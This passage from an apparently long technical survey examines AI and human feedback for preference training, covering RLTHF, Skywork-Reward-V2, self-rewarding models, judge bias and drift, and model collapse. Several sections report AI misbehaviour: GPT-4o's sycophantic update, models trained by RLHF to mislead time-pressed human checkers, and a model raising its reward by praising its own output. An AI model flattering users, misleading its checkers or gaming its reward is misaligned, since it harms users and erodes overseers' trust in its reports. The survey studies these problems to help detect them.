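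Xu and colleagues then used the final reward model to relabel each full dataset and ran DPO on the result, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model. These are the win rates:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
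| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| The datasets' original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did better than human labels on every pair, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its cleaner data. The last two rows differ because the team altered the human labels before the experiments.

### A human standard edited by a reward model

Many human labels in both datasets are wrong. This would cause trouble for RLTHF in particular, because mislabeled pairs tend to land in the part of the ranking that the method sends to people. The team therefore trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the edited labels as the correct human answers in all the experiments.

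Researchers often use reward gaps to clean preference data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a more cautious version, which averages the gaps from eight reward models trained with different random seeds and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. In RLTHF, though, the cleaning changes what the results mean, which is the study's main weakness.

The editing removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to learn, so the remaining ones are unusually easy for another reward model to predict. That helps explain an accuracy near 90%. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 reached 72.0% on unedited labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

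The edited labels also contain information that a real user of the method wouldn't have. The reward model that edited them had learned from all 161,000 human labels in HH-RLHF, so each label the team looked up reflected thousands of other people's judgments. If a company paid for 9,700 new labels, each would reflect only one person's opinion. Many of them would concern close pairs, on which Meta's labellers agreed least, and RLTHF would copy each mistake four times.

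Xu and colleagues cite the DPO results to defend the editing. On HH-RLHF, training on the edited labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original labels, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they made wrong. On TL;DR the difference was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The same figures weaken the case that people were the better labellers. Before the editing, human labels beat GPT-4o's by 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on TL;DR, differences too small to distinguish from chance with about 4,000 test prompts. This is close to the tie Google found. Most of the advantage for human labels on HH-RLHF appeared only after a reward model had revised a quarter of them.

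RLTHF's ranking clearly finds AI labels that differ from a consistent standard much more efficiently than random checks do. How much effort this would save with real labellers is uncertain. Selection also doesn't always help when the aim is to choose which new pairs to label in online DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) argues for choosing those pairs at random. Its labels came from reward models and GPT-5 judges.

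### How Skywork-Reward-V2 spread human judgments over millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources into a collection called SynPref-40M and tried to sort the good labels from the bad. The company employed people to read the pairs. More than 99% of the collection contains prompts or answers that language models wrote.

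The first of the work's two stages covered about a million pairs. Language models wrote a short profile of each pair, giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. People then labelled some of the pairs with the help of the profiles, which they corrected where necessary. These pairs became the *gold* set. AI judges labelled other pairs, which became the *silver* set.

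The AI judges that labelled the silver set used human labels as examples. For each pair, the system searched the gold set for similar pairs and put up to eight of them, with their human labels, into the judge's prompt. Several language models judged each pair repeatedly, and the system combined their votes.

The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Its mistakes determined which pairs the AI judges would label next. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability $p$ of winning, the number of similar new pairs fetched was

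$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a hesitant correct one ($p=0.6$) four, and a confident correct one ($p=0.9$) only one. The team repeated the cycle eight times.

RLTHF looks for pairs where the reward model disagrees with the AI label, while Skywork's method looks for pairs where the reward model disagrees with the human label. Skywork's method can therefore also find mistakes that the AI judges make consistently, as long as the gold set includes some examples of them.

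The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone and used it to check the remaining pairs' existing labels. A label passed if this gold model and either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges agreed with it. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and with 92% of those they reversed. With two older Skywork reward models in their place, the figures were 71% and 60%.

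Liu and colleagues report that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The actual number was probably far lower, since their reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months comes to roughly 100,000, or 0.4% of the final dataset. The fewer than 20 annotators included some of the paper's authors, who were unpaid. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

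The best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A version that also trained on the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, reached 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

The new reward model also worked better in reinforcement learning. It raised a Llama 3.1 8B policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 after SFT to 40.9, while an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters raised it only to 34.4. The new model also raised a Qwen 2.5 7B policy from 40.0 to 52.3, although the reward model was built on Llama. In *RewardBench 2*, much smaller differences in origin between the reward model and the policy had caused serious problems, so better labels may partly make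 up for such a mismatch.

### Which kind of human help mattered

To measure what the human work contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of labelling and compared how much each improved a reward model that started from a small seed set of good pairs. Having AI judges alone filter new pairs added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, while having people filter them added 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples added another 0.9 points.

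A longer test confirmed that the AI judges didn't catch up over time. After eight rounds without human guidance, the reward model scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the version with guidance. Also reversing the rejected labels raised the guided version's score to 83.0, but the unguided version's only to 74.5.

The most informative experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
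|---|---|---|
| Seed data only, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the written profile | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. The team had first checked that the three sets were about equally useful, and reward models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of one another. A gain of 0.4 points is therefore not a clear improvement, and the 0.7 points that the profile added barely exceeds that difference. Differences between the sets are much less likely to explain the 2.1 points from the full protocol.

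So people who simply read two answers and picked one, as in most human preference data, contributed very little. The benefit came when they could look things up. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and other leading models. For objective questions, a language model had usually marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. Annotators were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model.

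Language models had also written the criteria, and people only corrected them. So a "human" label in the gold set is the decision of a trained person who has read an AI-written guideline, searched the web and seen one or more AI verdicts. Time may also have mattered, since checking a fact takes longer than forming an impression. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra time people spent using them.

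Some of the gain may come from removing ambiguous pairs from the training data rather than from better labels. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues noticed that the benchmarks also consist mostly of pairs with a clear winner, so this filtering would raise the scores even if the remaining labels stayed the same. The human-methods test also kept the other parts of the pipeline, including the silver labels guided by gold examples. The 2.3 points from people and the 0.9 from those examples add up to the 3.2 in the last row.

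### Whether the AI judges had the same tools

The AI judges and the people probably had very different tools, so the contrast between 0.1 points for AI judges and 2.3 for people is weaker evidence for human labels than it looks. Liu and colleagues gave the AI judges the annotators' guidelines, but removed the web search instructions for models that couldn't search. They list the models for the early stages, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, without search. Judges with search, including versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, joined only in the final stage, and the experiment covered the first round.

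The fairer comparison is with people who also had no tools. They added 0.4 points, and the AI judges added 0.1. A gap that small could easily be due to the choice of pairs.

A second test supports this reading and adds an exception. Liu and colleagues had the gold pairs labelled again in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
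|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, shown similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, people without AI tools were only six points ahead of the AI judges, and they disagreed with the gold labels almost one time in five. On subjective pairs, they led by 13 points. One would expect people to keep an advantage there, because a judge can't use a search engine to find out which of two stories readers will enjoy more. However, the comparison favours methods that resemble the one used to produce the gold labels, so the 93% doesn't show that guided AI judges were more accurate than people.

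Tools help AI judges too. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and code execution. For one test, they inserted errors into one answer of each pair of long factual answers. With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. But with a more careful prompt, which had GPT-4o write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and averaged 77% on the rest. On other tasks, tools improved the judges' labels in many cases but not all.

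People and AI judges depend heavily on how the developer sets up the task. Skywork's annotators gained most from the tools, while GPT-4o got most of the available improvement from better instructions. This casts some doubt on RLTHF's starting point, because Xu and colleagues deliberately left GPT-4o's prompt untuned.

The tools a judge needs depend on what it has to assess. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge of web pages did better with the code and a screenshot than with the code alone, and best when it could operate the page. A human tester would also operate the page, because someone who reads only the source code can miss faults that appear after a click.

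Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the AI-only figure of 0.1 is out of date. When they combined the verdicts of all the AI judges used in the project, including the late additions, the combined verdicts averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the standard 8B reward model (85.8). The judges were better at recognising correct answers on a benchmark of checkable questions (89.6 against 83.4), while the reward model was slightly better at predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena's users (77.3 against 75.7). Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to label millions of pairs with the strongest of these judges, so they leave open whether fully automatic labelling would now work.

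### Asking people only when the judge is unsure

Neither project shows how well real people do on the pairs that are difficult for an AI judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their task, fact-checking single sentences written by Gemini, is simpler than choosing between two answers, but they had reliable ground-truth labels for all 1,918 sentences.

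The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. Overall, the checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, while the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

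By the formula at the start, these sentences gained an average of 0.11 correct labels each, or about 30 in total. Since each sentence had about five or six human ratings, it took roughly 50 ratings to gain one correct label. RLTHF's looked-up labels were right by definition, so its experiments made human correction appear to need far less labeling than this.

Asking people only about the sentences the AI checker was unsure of also missed many of its errors. The checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, but it was confident about some 125 of those, so no person reviewed them.

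Jain and colleagues next had the AI assist the human raters. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. Once raters had become more skilled with practice, the evidence alone no longer helped, and some of the other kinds of assistance made their ratings worse.

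This matters for Skywork's gold labels because its annotators saw AI verdicts on many objective pairs. Their training and the rule against relying entirely on a model may have kept them from simply adopting those verdicts. If not, some gold labels are AI verdicts that a person approved. Any bias in them would spread to the silver set through the examples, and to millions of other pairs through the gold reward model.

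### Weighting human and AI labels

A developer who already has both human and AI labels can also use the training data to estimate how much each kind is worth. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took 155,577 pairs labelled by users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 AI labels, or on both.

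The 45,000 human labels gave a lower error on held-out pairs than the 110,000 AI labels did. Adding the AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement.

The result changed when the team gave each training pair its own weight. They calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained reward model's error on a separate set of trusted pairs, then adjusted the weights to reduce that error. This gave helpful pairs more weight and harmful ones less, whether a human or an AI had labelled them. With the weights, AI labels alone worked almost as well as human labels, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

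Gemini 3 Flash is a much newer judge than GPT-4o, so the experiment shows that each human label can still be more useful than an AI label. It is weaker evidence that human labels are more accurate, because the trusted and test pairs also appear to come from Arena's users, and a reward model trained on those users' votes has an advantage in predicting their other votes. Ordinary users labelled the training pairs, but specialists, whom companies pay far more for judgments on medicine, law or difficult code, might do considerably better, particularly with the search and AI tools that Skywork's annotators had.

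## Self-Rewarding Language Models and the GPT-4o update: feedback that drifts

Feedback that was accurate at the start of a project can be misleading by the end, and this drift has three main causes. The developer may replace the AI judge with a version that labels the same answers differently. The policy may learn to write answers that the judge scores wrongly, which is how a reward model goes out of date. Or a model may train on its own judgments, so its errors in one round affect the model that judges the next.

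### A new version of the judge

Replacing a judge can change the scores even when the system it evaluates stays the same. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that suggests improvements to websites and uses an AI judge to decide whether each suggestion is useful. To test the judge, three people labelled 43 suggestions. Cohen's kappa between GPT-5.4's judgments and their majority vote was 0.48, and it rose to 0.59 when the team switched to the newer GPT-5.5.

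Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items two labellers agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says "useful". If both say it half the time, they would agree on 50% of items by chance, so 80% agreement means a kappa of 0.6. If both say it 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 80% agreement means a kappa slightly below zero.

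With 43 suggestions and chance agreement near 50%, the rise in kappa from 0.48 to 0.59 means that the judge and people agreed on about two more suggestions, which is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better judge. Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.4 to be harsh had already raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the kappa of 0.72 between their human labellers as the ceiling, but the labellers reached it only after discussing their disagreements. Before that, their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, was 0.38.

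The new judge was also much more lenient. GPT-5.4 rated 45% of the system's suggestions as useful, and GPT-5.5 rated 64% as useful. A developer who compared last month's score from the old judge with this month's from the new one would see a 19-point gain even if the system hadn't changed. The ranking of the three systems in the test stayed the same because the new judge was more lenient towards all of them. For the same reason, this kind of drift affects preference pairs less than ratings. If a judge adds a point to every answer, the better answer in each pair still scores higher.

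### A model that labels its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as both the policy and the judge. The team, at Meta and New York University, wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, which a frozen reward model can't do.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A language model had written the judging examples, and the team kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as human rankings did. Training then went in rounds:

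1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, with a point for each of five qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless they tied, and DPO on these pairs produced the model for the next round.

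The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

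The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates aren't adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts blind and preferred the later models. This supports the result, though people can favour long answers too. Scores on mathematics and science questions with known answers fell slightly.

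The model also became a better judge, mostly because of human rankings. Training on judging examples based on those rankings raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added only three points. The test used existing answers that people had ranked, so it couldn't measure how well the model judged its own newer, longer answers. The model's training also didn't rely entirely on its own feedback, because the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

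### What happened in later rounds

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the same method for four rounds, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. To control length, the team chose the shortest of the answers that scored close to the best. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.9% after the first round to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% after the next three. Self-rewarding can therefore improve a model without making its answers steadily longer, but the fourth round added little.

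By one measure, the judge showed no sign of improving over four rounds. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the original Llama model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% after the first round and 53.0% after the fourth. With so few pairs, these differences could be chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found another reason for the slowdown. They also ran four rounds, on Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-4o mini score the pairs. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold because the model's worst answers had become nearly as good as its best. They argue that DPO's gradient vanishes when the two answers are nearly alike. The labels probably got worse as well. If the quality gap starts at one standard deviation of the judge's error, and that error is normally distributed, the judge picks the better answer 84%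 of the time. After the gap shrinks ninefold, it does so only 54% of the time.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues took rejected answers from the original SFT model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's. After four rounds, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 25.7%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. As in delta learning, older and weaker answers were useful because they kept the chosen and rejected answers distinct. Wang and colleagues also tried using a separate judge model, AutoJ, instead of having the model judge itself. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging and the 13-billion-parameter version did better, so the model had no special advantage in judging its own answers.

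### How a small bias grows

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also tried to train the judge. The same model took on a third role as a *meta-judge*, which compared two of its own evaluations of an answer. The better evaluation became the chosen one in a preference pair, and the model was trained with DPO on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers. After four rounds the win rate reached 39.4%, four points above self-rewarding alone.

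But the meta-judge's biases grew quickly. The rate at which it favoured the evaluation with the higher score rose from 63% to 98% in one round. When both evaluations gave the same score, the rate at which it picked the first one rose from 48% to 88%. Over two rounds, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from very good ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

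A simplified model shows why this can happen. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which proves guarantees for self-rewarding, the reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to an answer. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $r=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ and the current policy as the reference, that gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

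With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is an improvement if the more common answer is right, but if it's wrong, training makes the model almost certain of a mistake. A judge that writes out its reasoning uses a different reward, but the effect is similar whenever it gives high scores to the kind of answer it already tends to write.

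A model can also get worse without a biased judge. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model that improved rapidly under a basic reinforcement learning method, then lost the ability to write correct code, although the task hadn't changed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise concludes that training dynamics alone can cause such a decline, even when the reward measures the right thing.

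### Order and length

Older judge models had severe position bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to choose between summaries of news articles, then swapped the order of the summaries. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 89%. Averaging over both orders removes most of this bias from the labels, but it also shows that the smaller judges' choices depended little on the summaries themselves.

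Length is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of length separately from that of content, using 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The 102 researchers who voted showed no clear preference for longer answers, but two of the four AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred them. Telling the judges to ignore length changed no more than 3% of their verdicts.

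### Preference for a model's own text

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own answers above others of equal quality. Panickssery and colleagues detected it in summaries without using human ratings. For example, GPT-4 might prefer its own summary to Llama's with an average confidence of 0.7, while Llama prefers its own to GPT-4's with 0.5. If the two judges agreed about quality, their confidences would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.2, so at least one judge favours itself. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models the researchers tested.

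Researchers suspected that models favoured their own text because they recognised it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose as recognition improved. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source, sometimes wrongly. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama on either. Recognition therefore contributes in some cases, but a judge may also favour text in its own style without recognising it as its own.

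Later work has made the size of the effect less certain. A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong one from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges differed a good deal. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places, with the largest differences for two GPT judges. A developer therefore can't assume a standard correction and has to measure each judge on the task in question.

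### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

For students $i$ and $j$, let $w_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate over $j$ according to its own teacher, and $\bar w_i$ the average of the win rates that the two teachers give it. The leakage score is

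$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the scores were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger Qwen student. The score measures only how the two judges differ, so any preference they share cancels out. The near-zero result therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly.

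The bias fell when the judge was less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between teacher and judge, or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it supplies only preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

In the last row, the student wrote both answers and the teacher only chose between them. Leakage was much smaller than when the student imitated the teacher's answers, so AI labels pass on less of a judge's style than AI answers do. But this was one round of DPO, and leakage is probably larger when a developer trains against the same judge for many rounds.

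When asked which answers came from their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing, but a small trained classifier picked the right student out of three 82% of the time. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Much of the favouritism therefore came from tone and rhythm, which students pick up easily.

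### What people like and what AI judges like

The differences between people and judges go beyond length and authorship. Hou and colleagues measured how a change in the citations affects an answer's chance of winning. Each figure is the effect of a difference of one standard deviation:

| | Human voters | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +5.2 to +7.5 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −12.8 (Skywork), −2.1 (Llama), no clear effect (Gemma, Qwen) |

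Unlike people, the judges could not open the sources. They still gave more weight to variety, which they could see on the page without knowing whether the sources supported the claims. A policy trained on such labels could learn to cite many different papers without learning to cite ones that support its claims. It can also learn different habits from two judges with the same overall accuracy. For example, Skywork's labels would discourage citations much more than Qwen's would.

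In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. In the real data, popular answers were more emotional and more memorably written, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A formula that predicted the intended level of the AI answers could not predict real votes.

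The study measures what models write when they aim for votes, not which answers they choose as judges. Votes also don't measure quality, since an answer may be popular because it is funny or says what readers already believe. Zhang and colleagues' results show that AI feedback misses something about users, but they don't show that developers should train on votes instead. OpenAI ran into problems in 2025 when it made user reactions part of the reward.

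### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This habit of telling users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

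In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering answer three points more. If user feedback is added with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher even though no user has changed their mind, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards flattery.

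The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update. The trial wasn't an independent check on the reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement and confidence

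Human labels had shown the same weakness before. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. The team also had people compare answers to users who held common misconceptions. People usually preferred a helpful correction to a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

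In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants received advice on personal conflicts from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again, so thumbs-up data would count the sycophantic advice as a success.

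A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Training can exploit such mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a model's answers under time pressure. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, although the model had not improved at the tasks.

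### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also narrow what it is able to write. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety when each generation of models learns from text by the previous one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and the next model learns from 1,000 samples. The chance that none of them is of that kind is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If a rare kind of answer drops out of the training data, the next model has no examples of it to learn from and may never produce it again. Common kinds of answer remain, so the output becomes more uniform with every generation, even if no judge prefers uniform answers.

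In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and continued for several generations. The models got steadily worse when synthetic text replaced all the original data. Keeping a random 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller, because it could restore rare kinds of text that had disappeared from the synthetic data.

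Adding synthetic data to the old data does less harm than replacing the old data with synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression. If each generation trains only on the latest synthetic data, the error from noise grows linearly with the number of generations. If all earlier data is kept, that error never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.6$ times its original value.

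Filtering helps in another way, by removing bad samples before the next model learns from them. Let a share $p$ of the answers be correct, and let a filter keep correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of correct answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With $p=0.6$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, it rises from 60% to 82%. The filter can make many mistakes and still help, as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. That condition may not hold for the consistent mistakes of a model that filters its own answers, because the model rates them as correct. Filtering also can't restore a rare kind of answer that the model no longer writes, so developers need real data as well.

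These results apply only partly to preference training, which doesn't normally copy all of a model's output. Self-rewarding is a kind of filter, since it chooses the best of several answers. But the model does the filtering itself, and the process also reduces variety, as the shrinking gap reported by Wang and colleagues shows.

### Checks for drift

The most basic check is to run every new version of the judge on a fixed set of pairs with trusted human labels. This catches a changed judge before any training happens. The set needs to be fairly large, since with 500 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. The main weakness is that the answers never change, so a judge can keep its score on last year's answers while misjudging the ones the policy writes now. Overall accuracy also hides losses on one kind of prompt that are offset by gains on another,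 so the developer should look at each kind separately.

Other checks cover some of these gaps:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels on the policy's latest answers | Answers that have moved beyond what the judge scores well | Flattery or false confidence that the labellers like too |
| Scores from old and new judges on the same saved answers | A change in leniency | Errors that both judges make |
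| A second judge from another model family | Self-preference and leakage | Tastes that the families share |
| Length, variety, average score and order reversals, tracked by round | Known biases as they grow | Any habit nobody thought to measure |
| Tests that a program can mark | Lost skills, such as mathematics | Tone, honesty and most open-ended requests |
| Tests for a specific fault, such as sycophancy | That fault, even if users like it | Faults nobody has yet noticed |

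Developers can also build a check into the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments respond, found that a model had learned to raise its score by praising its own output. The team based part of the reward on rules that don't depend on a judge's opinion, and gave no credit for self-praise when only one output was correct.

With a few human labels, a developer can estimate how a judge differs from people and correct for it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that the judge's hidden score $Z^l$ for an answer depends on the human one, $Z^h$, and on measurable features $X$ such as length:

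$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma^{\top}X$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling factor, not the strength of the KL penalty. If the entry of $\gamma$ for length is clearly above zero, the judge rewards length more than people do, and the developer can subtract the excess. The method corrects only for features on the list, and the developer must re-estimate $\gamma$ whenever the judge changes. It also takes human labels as the standard, so if people reward flattery, the corrected judge will too.

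## Rubric graders and on-policy distillation: AI feedback without fixed preference pairs

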